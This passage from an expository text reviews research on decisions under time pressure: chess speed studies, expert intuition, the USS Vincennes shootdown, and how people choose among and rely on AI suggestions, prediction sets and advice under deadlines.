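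Whether time pressure hurts experts less than others is harder to settle. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied games in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, leaving him little time for each move. His results were only slightly below his normal rating. However, he is one exceptional player, and his results also depended on his opponents.

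Another argument compares players' rankings in blitz and slow chess. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if fast recognition accounts for much of chess skill, players who are good at blitz should also be good at slow chess. They are, but this is weak evidence that players lose little strength in blitz, because the ranking would be the same if every player lost 575 rating points. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) challenges the argument's assumption that blitz leaves hardly any time to calculate.

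*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tested the idea more directly, using games from an online chess server and world championship matches. With shorter time limits, the difference in skill between two players predicted the winner less well. The strong players had apparently lost some of the advantage that the theory predicted they would keep. Luck may also affect short games more, for instance when a player runs out of time in a winning position, which would narrow the gap. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which both experts and novices generally played better moves when they had more time.

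A naive comparison of thinking time and move quality suggests that chess players do better when they decide faster. Regan examined players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 team championship for seniors. The moves they made within 10 seconds matched the quality expected at a rating of 3235, higher than that of any human player. The moves they spent 5 to 10 minutes on matched a rating of 1460. Regan presents this result as a reproduction of one in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), which timed and scored the moves of professionals.

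A link between longer thinking and worse chess moves doesn't show that thinking causes errors, because hard positions both take longer and produce more errors, as hard items do in experiments that mix them with easy ones. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) avoided some of this problem by studying positions that computers have solved completely, where the correct move is certain. They found that the difficulty of the position influenced blunders more than the time available did.

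Russek and colleagues studied how players divided their thinking time in over 12 million online chess games. They estimated how much thinking would help in each position by comparing a chess program's best move after a very shallow search with its best move after a deep search. Players spent longer on positions where the deep search found a much better move, and stronger players did so more consistently. Part of a strong player's skill is therefore recognising when a first idea needs checking.

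### When to trust a quick judgment

Chess masters and fire commanders may be unusual. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment, worked with Klein for several years to find out why their views of experts differed so much. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgment.

The environment has to be regular enough that the cues a person can notice are reliably linked to what happens next. Chance can still play a part, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands to bad luck but can learn the odds because they are stable. Political forecasts many years ahead fail this condition, and long experience of making them doesn't help much.

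The person also needs long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters get it when they aim a hose. One commander in the fireground study knew the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the source of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded the source was further inside. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom hear about the diseases they missed. A code reviewer who never finds out which approved changes later failed has the same problem as the radiologists.

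People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and probably gave them the disease.

A person can meet the two conditions for one task and not for the next. The chiefs at the pumping station had years of practice, but with other kinds of fire. They realized that they did not know what to do, but people often feel as sure about judgments they have no basis for as about sound ones, so Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide.

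### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the crew's statements with the ship's computer records.

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The scheduled flight to Dubai was 27 minutes late, and a sailor who checked the airline timetable missed it. He also reported a radio identification code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the recordings contain only a civilian code for the airliner. The sailor had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft.

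From then on, several members of the crew treated the aircraft as a fighter. It did not answer radio warnings. Someone suggested that it might be an airliner, and the captain acknowledged this, but other crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, as an attacker might. According to the recordings, the aircraft was climbing the whole time, and was at about 12,000 feet when the captain fired. He had known about the possible threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds.

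The investigators found that the ship's systems had worked properly, and they did not find anyone negligent. They concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably played a large part, and that one key crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

By the recognition-primed model, the Vincennes crew misread the situation early because of a wrong cue, and then failed to notice the facts that should have corrected them. The officer in the burning house noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not match his expectations. On the Vincennes, the altitude and identification code did not fit the crew's reading, but the captain received false versions of both. Klein describes a similar pattern among his 25 poor decisions, in which people had the information they needed but explained away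 each clue that contradicted their first impression.

The crew did not meet the two conditions well either. They had trained for air attacks in exercises but had never faced a real one, and an exercise in which the approaching aircraft usually turns out to be hostile prepares a crew poorly for a strait with many airliners. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in the gun battle, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

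The captain was under severe time pressure but had several times as long to choose an action as most of the fire commanders took. A few more minutes would have helped only if someone had used them to read the altitude again.

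## Choosing among several AI-proposed options

A fire commander who recognises a situation usually considers one action at a time. AI tools often show several at once, such as three replies to an email, five versions of a function or a list of possible diagnoses. A computer can produce another option in seconds, but each one adds to what the user has to read.

The Hick–Hyman law doesn't predict how long it takes to read an AI draft, because the law applies to signals that people know in advance, and nobody knows what a draft contains before reading it. On G. C.'s line, choosing among four drafts would take 306 ms longer than with a single draft. People read silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who supervise several AI coding agents. At that speed, a 200-word reply takes 50 seconds to read, and four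 of them take 3 minutes 20 seconds.

The time needed to read all the drafts therefore grows in proportion to their number, and going back to compare them takes additional time. People can save time by taking the first acceptable draft, as the fire commanders did, but then they get no benefit from the drafts they haven't read.

### What another draft is worth

Suppose the engineer asks an AI tool for several drafts of the change to the refund program. Their quality has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within one unit of the average. She spends ten minutes reviewing and scoring each one, then takes the draft with the highest score. Her scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality.

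If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of n scores lies on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean. The value of mₙ is 0.56 for two drafts, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. A draft that scores one standard deviation above average is only 0.6 above average in quality, because part of the high score is her own error. The expected gain over taking a single draft is therefore

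gain = 0.6 × mₙ

which is 0.34 for two drafts, 0.51 for three, 0.62 for four and 0.85 for eight. The second draft adds 0.34, the third 0.17, the fourth 0.11 and the eighth only 0.04, but each takes another ten minutes to read.

How many drafts she should read depends on how much time better quality saves her. If an improvement of one standard deviation saves an hour of later repairs, the second draft saves an expected 20 minutes, the third about 10 and the fourth less than 7. Each draft takes about 10 minutes to read, so the second is worth reading, the third breaks even and the fourth is not worth reading. If the same improvement saves an eight-hour day, even the eighth draft saves about 20 minutes. Her skill at judging drafts also matters. If her judgments have a correlation of only 0.3 with actual quality, every gain halves, so people who judge poorly benefit least from extra drafts.

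Drafts from one model often resemble one another, which also reduces the gain. If s is the correlation between the quality of any two drafts, and her errors stay as large as before, the gain becomes

gain = mₙ (1 − s) / √(1 − s + 1.78)

where 1.78 is the variance of the errors in a score that correlates 0.6 with quality. When s is 0.5, four drafts are worth no more than two unrelated ones and take twice as long to read.

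Time pressure changes the result more. Suppose she has ten minutes in total, regardless of the number of drafts. Suppose also that she spends the first minute on each draft only learning how it is organised, and that halving the rest of the time on a draft doubles the variance of her errors. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Drafts | Ten minutes on each | Ten minutes on each, similar drafts (s = 0.5) | Ten minutes in all |
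|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

A reviewer with a fixed ten minutes does best with three or four drafts, and does worse with eight than with two. With eight, she has only 15 useful seconds for each draft, and her choice is close to random.

The calculation leaves out the option of repairing a draft. She could spend the ten minutes for a second draft on finding and correcting faults in the first, which may raise its quality by more than 0.34. The calculation also measures quality relative to the average draft, so it doesn't establish whether the best draft is good enough.

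AI-proposed options can all share the same fault. *HiLDe* (2025) compared a coding assistant with a conventional one that offered up to five complete versions of each piece of code. Many participants found the versions nearly identical, and some had trouble seeing what differed. One picked the first version almost every time. Every solution written with the conventional assistant stored passwords insecurely, and according to its logs, the assistant had suggested only one method, which was unsafe. Several people also took repetition as a sign that the code was correct, including one who thought a recurring pattern must be "standard procedure".

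### Choice overload

The engineer in the example reads every draft and picks one. People who face many options may instead give up on choosing, an effect psychologists call choice overload.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a jam-tasting booth in a Californian grocery shop. When the booth displayed 24 jams, 60% of passing shoppers stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar. When it displayed six, 40% stopped and 30% of them bought one. Of all passing shoppers, about 2% bought jam after the large display and 12% after the small one.

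Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. The results varied widely, with more options doing harm in some experiments and helping in others. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results and found that more options did harm when they were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (for instance because of a deadline), when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they meant to choose rather than browse.

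Few of these conditions apply when someone who knows roughly what to say sees three short replies to an email, while most apply when an engineer has a minute to compare three long versions of unfamiliar code. But the experiments mainly measured whether people chose at all and how satisfied they were afterwards, not whether they chose correctly. Someone who feels overloaded by an AI tool's options can also just accept the top one.

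### Suggestions for writers and programmers

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021), Buschek, Zürn and Eiband had 156 people write four emails each, with zero, one, three or six AI suggestions on screen at a time. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from GPT-2, an early language model.

| Suggestions shown | Time per email | Time to pick a suggestion | Lists from which people took one | Accepted suggestions that people edited |
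|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 s | – | – | – |
| 1 | 188 s | 2.4 s | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 209 s | 4.0 s | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 247 s | 5.5 s | 19% | 18% |

In Buschek and colleagues' study, people took 51 seconds longer per email with six suggestions than with none. That difference and the one between six suggestions and one were statistically significant, but the smaller differences were not. When people had more suggestions to choose from, they accepted them more often and edited them less, so the longer lists helped them find phrases that fitted. The emails did not get longer, and the researchers did not score them for quality, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved them.

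People took 3.1 seconds longer to pick a suggestion when shown six instead of one, about eight times the increase G. C.'s line predicts. But they took only 2.3 times as long, so the time grew less than proportionally with the number of suggestions. These times cover only lists from which people accepted a suggestion, and they may have stopped reading once they found a phrase they liked. In lists of six, people took the top suggestion 5.8% of the time and the bottom one 1.6%. The model ranked its suggestions by likelihood, so this difference may reflect their quality as well as their position.

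GPT-2's phrases were short and often poor, and a quarter of the participants criticised their quality. Current models write whole replies, so each option takes longer to read but is more likely to be usable. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), ten people wrote replies to hateful posts, with and without an assistant that offered several suggestions. Nine of the ten took longer with the assistant, and their peers rated the assisted replies higher on all five measures. The logs were too coarse to show whether people spent the extra time comparing suggestions, experimenting or revising. The study had no single-suggestion condition, so it can't separate the effect of offering several suggestions from the effect of AI help.

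In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed essays by 247 people who had five minutes for each of two short pieces. Some wrote alone, some received comments from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some received comments from both, each with its own role. Compared with essays written alone, essays scored 0.33 points higher with one assistant and 0.23 points higher with two, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference between one and two assistants was not significant, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused. Because the time limit was fixed, any time they spent reading the second assistant's comments left less time for writing.

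An extra option can also slow down someone who did not ask for it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that wrote a code change in response to each reviewer's comment. In a randomised trial, showing these changes to the reviewers substantially slowed their reviews, and a later trial kept the changes collapsed. The changes were meant for the programmer who had to act on the comment, so the reviewers had to read more for little benefit.

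An AI assistant can offer options for parts of a draft instead of several whole drafts. *HiLDe* tested a coding assistant that highlighted the points where the model was uncertain and offered alternatives there with short explanations. People's code had 31% fewer security flaws on average than with an assistant that offered five versions (2.67 against 3.89), but they took about twice as long to accept a suggestion (76 seconds against 36). They reported about the same mental effort. The highlights and explanations may account for much of the improvement, but the design also spares people from reading the parts that are the same in every version.

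Developers who run AI agents in parallel seldom have several agents solve the same problem and then pick the best solution. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 such developers, who typically ran three agents at once, and 11 split the work so that the agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that overlapping work took "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than doing the tasks in turn. The interviews are weak evidence about choosing among rival solutions, because a developer could discard all but one instead of merging them.

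### Short lists that probably contain the answer

Some questions have one right answer from a fixed list, such as which object a photograph shows. For these questions, an AI system can offer a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability. The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each answer a probability.

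Suppose the stated probability is 95% and the designer has 99 correctly labeled photographs. The designer records the probability the model gave to each photograph's correct label, ranks these 99 numbers from highest to lowest, and takes the 95th, which might be 0.08. For a new photograph, the program lists every label with a probability of at least 0.08. A clear photograph of a cat, with 0.97 for "cat", gets only that label. A blurred one, with 0.45 for "cat", 0.30 for "fox" and 0.20 for "dog", gets all three. If the new photographs come from the same source as the 99, the list will contain the correct label at least 95% of the time on average, though the rate may be lower for some types of photograph.

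How often a person who chooses from the list is right depends on two probabilities:

accuracy = P(the list contains the answer) × P(the person picks it, if it is there)

A longer list of AI-proposed options is more likely to include the right answer, but it usually makes a person less likely to pick that answer from the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) models a person who picks from the list at random. If the list has three labels and a 95% chance of including the right one, that person would be right only 32% of the time. The list is useful to the extent that the person knows something the AI doesn't.

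*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal prediction sets with a fixed list of the three likeliest labels and with no help. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to name objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in sentences. The sets held between 1.7 and 2.5 labels on average and contained the correct answer about as often as the fixed lists. People were more accurate with the sets on all three tasks. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with the sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists. When the sets for this task were larger, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets held a single label.

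People were clearly faster with the sets of suggested labels only when classifying names. Reading a list and deciding how far to trust it takes time, which can cancel the time saved by considering fewer labels. On two of the three tasks, the model's first guess was also right more often than the people it was helping. On emotions, its first guess was right 67.2% of the time.

Larger sets tend to go with harder items, so lower accuracy with larger sets doesn't by itself show that set size reduces accuracy. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) therefore showed the same images with sets of different sizes. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Except on very easy images, people were more likely to be right with a smaller set, provided it contained the answer.

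In the same study, some people had to choose a label from the list, while others could also pick one outside it. Those restricted to the list were more accurate, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever it lacked the correct label. The others presumably left the list by mistake more often than they left it correctly. This result depends on the lists rarely omitting the correct label. If the images had differed from those used to set the threshold, the lists might have omitted it more often, and people restricted to them could not have corrected the error.

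Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested unfamiliar images and far longer lists. They asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 options, with no help, the model's first guess, its ten most likely labels or a prediction set. On hard photographs of the familiar type, people with prediction sets got 74.2% right when the sets were relatively small (about 8 labels on average) and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. The small and large sets were for different photographs, so some of the gap reflects difficulty.

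On hard photographs distorted with effects such as blur or snow, the model's first guess was nearly always wrong. On photographs for which the model proposed a set of about 30 labels, people who saw the set were right 45.1% of the time, compared with 23.6% with no help and 16.9% with only the first guess. The long list gave them clues, while the single guess misled them. On photographs with sets of about 91 labels, people who saw the set did no better than people with no help (51.1% against 52.2%). People often failed to pick the right label even when it was in the set.

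Limiting a person's options can also help in a sequence of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game. For some players, an AI system narrowed the actions available at each step and left the choice to them. These players did about 30% better than players without this help, and slightly better than the AI system playing alone.

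These experiments used a fixed set of labels or actions. A radiologist may have a fixed list of diagnoses, but the engineer has no complete list of the faults her code could contain, and there is no list of all possible emails.

### More options as a source of ideas and checks

Extra options can help a writer who doesn't know what to say. In the email study, 22% of people mentioned inspiration when asked what they liked about the suggestions. Non-native English speakers took a suggestion more often than native speakers, and the gap widened with longer lists. Non-native speakers wrote slightly faster with one suggestion than with none (215 seconds against 234), while native speakers wrote slightly slower (148 against 140). These differences were not significant.

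Several sources can also keep different people's writing from converging. Kumar and colleagues found that the ideas in different people's essays had an average similarity of 0.735 when people wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was significant, but the difference between one and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). The two assistants came from different companies and had different roles, so adding a second copy of the same assistant might not have the same effect. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to prefer varied options, avoid offering too many, and point out how similar ones differ. It also suggests listing the most likely option first, which saves time but may encourage people to read no further.

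A second option also helps check the first. Suppose two AI systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the person knows which questions to check. Comparing two short answers takes seconds, much less than working out the answer. But if both systems always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the answers they agree on are still right only 80% of the time. The people who took repetition as proof of correct code were assuming that the versions' errors were independent, but versions from one model didn't have that independence.

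There is less evidence that people make good use of such disagreement. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people practised mathematics problems with an AI tutor, with two AI "peers" that made different kinds of mistake, with all three, or with no help. On a later test without AI, those who had practised with all three got about 65% right, against 59% for those with only the tutor and 42% for those with no help. The 6-point advantage over the tutor alone was not statistically significant, but only 315 people passed the researchers' checks, about half the number they had estimated they would need to detect a difference that size.

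## Taking AI advice under a deadline

An AI system often makes a single recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a label that marks a change as safe. The person has to accept or reject it, and a deadline limits how much they can check first. Time pressure makes the person's own judgment worse and can change how much weight they give the AI system's. In different experiments, hurried people relied on advice more, less or about as much as unhurried people. Comparing these results requires separating the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

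### When accepting advice is a mistake

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Help, or agreement with what the person already thought | Underreliance |
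| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | The person avoids the AI system's error |

These terms describe single decisions, and a policy that produces some overreliance can still be the best one available. For example, the automatic checker that labels changes sound or faulty is right 9 times in 10. An engineer who accepts 100 labels without looking is right on 90 and overrelies on the other 10. Her colleague rejects 5 of the 10 wrong labels, but also 9 of the 90 right ones. He overrelies half as often but is right on only 86.

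Accepting all of an AI system's advice makes sense if the system is right more often than the person, the person can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and their mistakes are about equally harmful. Hurrying lowers the person's accuracy but doesn't change the system's, so a hurried person can have good reason to rely on it more. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to treat automated suggestions as infallible, regardless of how reliable the system is.

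### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and people had to work out which of five medicines treated the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, a second-best one that also worked scored half a point, and the others scored nothing. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations averaged 0.70 points.

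In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when time ran out, though they could still answer after that. Some people got no AI advice, some saw it along with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. The table also shows overreliance, which Swaroop and colleagues measured as how often people gave the same answer as the AI system when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

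| Advice | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer significantly increased overreliance. It also made the advice more useful. People with advice did better than people without it by 0.11 points when there was no timer and by 0.23 points when there was.

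The help came from the puzzles where the AI system was right. Even if everyone who ignored a poor recommendation had found the best medicine, the puzzles with poor recommendations could have contributed only about 0.26 to the overall score of 0.74 for hurried people with AI advice. This group must therefore have scored at least 0.79 on the puzzles where the AI system recommended the best medicine, compared with 0.51 for hurried people working alone.

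The harm from poor recommendations is harder to measure, because people would have made some of the same choices without the AI. Someone who chooses the second-best medicine unaided gives the same answer as someone who follows an AI system's recommendation of it, and people in a hurry probably choose it more often.

The timed group that saw the advice with the puzzle earned about 1.1 points per minute, compared with 0.8 for the group that answered before seeing the advice and 0.7 for the group without advice. Someone who copied every recommendation, spending ten seconds on each, would have earned 4.2. That policy looks good only because the sole penalty for a wrong medicine in the task is a lost point, whereas a wrong medicine can harm a real patient.

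An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People kept up the pace after a timed block ended, so the blocks without timers did not accurately measure unhurried work. Any experiment that hurries people and then gives them more time could understate the effect of time pressure.

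Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants in the main experiment into two halves by how often they had followed poor recommendations. The half that followed them less often scored higher than both the AI system and the people working alone, while the other half did not beat both. Part of this result follows from the split itself, since people who avoid poor recommendations avoid errors. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

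A stable difference between people could reflect skill at the puzzles rather than an attitude towards AI, since someone who can solve them quickly has less need to copy the AI. Swaroop and colleagues found no statistically significant links between this difference and personality traits.

Some participants got different kinds of advice on different puzzles. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who overrelied more on the advice scored about 55% when it came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way, and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. This analysis was exploratory and used only a small part of the sample.

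### Advice better or worse than one's own judgment

The aid in Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, was slightly worse than the people it advised, whereas the AI system in the alien puzzles was better than hurried people. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They saw only a small part of the image at a time and moved the visible area with the mouse. For half of the images, the aid first told them whether the bag contained a threat.

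People with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of the images, and people with 5 seconds on 83.7%. Across both groups, accuracy was 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it. The aid was right 85% of the time, so following it tended to lower people's accuracy. But it was about as accurate as the 5-second group, so following it every time would not have lowered that group's accuracy on average.

How far a screener should trust this aid also depends on whether it raises an alarm or clears the bag. In each set of 60 images, half of which contained a threat, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat, so 22% of its 37 alarms and 4% of its 23 clearances were wrong. If a missed gun is far worse than an unnecessary search, the one wrong clearance may still matter more than the eight false alarms.

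More accurate aids can help hurried people a good deal. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs (72 of 78).

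The system's decisions improved people's accuracy at all three time limits, and most when time was short. When the system was wrong, however, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones at every limit. On average, people were also less accurate with the system's help than the system was alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct decisions as well as accepting wrong ones.

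Each person saw only two wrong decisions from the system at each time limit, which is little evidence about how often hurried people catch errors. The researchers had placed the errors on the pairs that a real face recognition system found closest to ambiguous. If people also found those pairs hard, they were less likely to correct the system than if the errors had been spread at random. An earlier experiment by the same group, with easier faces, showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant. The group thought people were already too accurate in that experiment for the system to help much.

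Similar results go back to at least 2009, when Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and matched or beat its performance. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, in which people sorted shapes, likewise found that an aid influenced people more on difficult items, and that an unreliable aid could hinder them.

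Suppose a person follows the aid on a share f of the items and relies on their own judgment for the rest, without knowing which of the aid's answers are wrong. Then

accuracy = f × (aid's accuracy) + (1 − f) × (person's accuracy)

Suppose time pressure lowers the person's own accuracy from 88% to 80% and raises f from 0.5 to 0.9. The table also shows the case where the person is hurried but doesn't rely on the aid more.

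| Aid's accuracy | Unhurried, f = 0.5 | Hurried, f = 0.5 | Hurried, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 85% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Hurried people gain by relying more on either aid, because both aids are more than 80% accurate. With the better aid, they end up more accurate than unhurried people, as Rice and Keller found. With the weaker aid, they end up less accurate, which a researcher might mistakenly blame on overreliance. To show that the extra reliance did harm, an experimenter would have to compare hurried people with and without the aid.

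### Which seconds the deadline removes

When people answer before they see the advice, a deadline can shorten the time for forming an opinion, the time for reconsidering it, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately in a spatial reasoning task and a task where people estimated the number of items on a screen. Shortening the time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. Shortening the time to weigh the AI system's suggestion made people less likely to follow it. Overall, people tended to keep their first answers.

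One explanation is that hurried people stay with whatever answer they already have. That answer is likely to be the AI system's if the advice is on the screen from the start. People who have to answer first already have their own answer and need time to change it. This would explain why overreliance increased less, and only marginally, among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first and then had a suggested 20 seconds to revise.

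This explanation also fits the face matching experiment, where only the viewing time was limited. People formed their first opinion from a 2-second glance and had no deadline for the final answer, so they had a weak opinion and plenty of time to give it up. However, neither experiment tested this explanation directly, and answering first doesn't always protect people. In a hotel review task described below, people answered first and still made worse use of advice under a time limit.

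### What a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 means

Many of these participants were novices at their task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. The pathology participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which helps determine whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. They judged 20 images alone and the same 20 two weeks later with an AI system's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI's estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and had substantial errors for the rest.

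Without the AI system, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With the system, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2. The system improved the estimates overall and seemed to help more under time pressure, but the extra benefit was not statistically significant.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI system, the experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected their own error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Of the 38 harmful switches, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without, or about 7% of the estimates in each condition. The experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice, because the advice was right for many of the 560 estimates.

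Average error fell even though harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. This is possible because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, while a small change near the line can cross it.

The harmful changes were also more serious under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But each average comes from only 19 cases with widely scattered errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

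Their measure of reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, which was a statistically significant difference. The formula is

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

The first estimate is the one the expert made alone two weeks earlier. If it is 20%, the AI system's is 60% and the final one is 40%, the final estimate is 20 points from each of the others, and the reliance is 0.5. A final estimate of 20% gives 0, and one of 60% gives 1. A score of 0.54 means that the final estimate was, roughly, a little closer to the AI system's than to the expert's first estimate. It doesn't mean that experts accepted 54% of the advice. The score includes reliance on both good and bad advice, so it doesn't measure overreliance.

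The formula also ignores whether the expert moved toward or away from the advice. An expert who first said 40%, saw advice of 60% and then said 20% would score 0.33.

A more serious problem is that people rarely give the same estimate twice. Suppose an expert estimates 30%, then two weeks later ignores advice of 50% and says 35%. The score is 5 / (5 + 15), or 0.25, even though the expert did not rely on the advice. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the countdown could raise the score even if the experts gave the AI system no extra weight. Rosbach and colleagues checked their result by fitting the final estimates as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI system's. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI system's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This check has the same weakness, because a less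 consistent first estimate predicts the final one less well.

Even if the rise is real, it may have been sensible. When two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the best weight to put on the advice is

P² / (P² + A²)

where P is the typical size of the person's errors and A that of the AI system's. If the two are equal, the best weight is 0.5. The countdown made the experts' own errors 13% larger, which raises the best weight to 0.56. This increase of 0.06 is the same size as the one in the experiment. The match depends on the assumption that experts and AI system started out equally accurate, and it says nothing about whether the experts trusted the right estimates. It does show that a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is no evidence of a bias by itself.

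In research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. By comparison, the pathologists gave the AI a fair amount of weight, though the measures are not identical. Experts with more years of experience relied on it less, while those who felt more confident working with it relied on it more. The study can't show whether that confidence led to the reliance or came from seeing an AI estimate close to their own.

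Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that time pressure in the clinic comes from the number of samples waiting, with no countdown on each one.

### Raising the stakes

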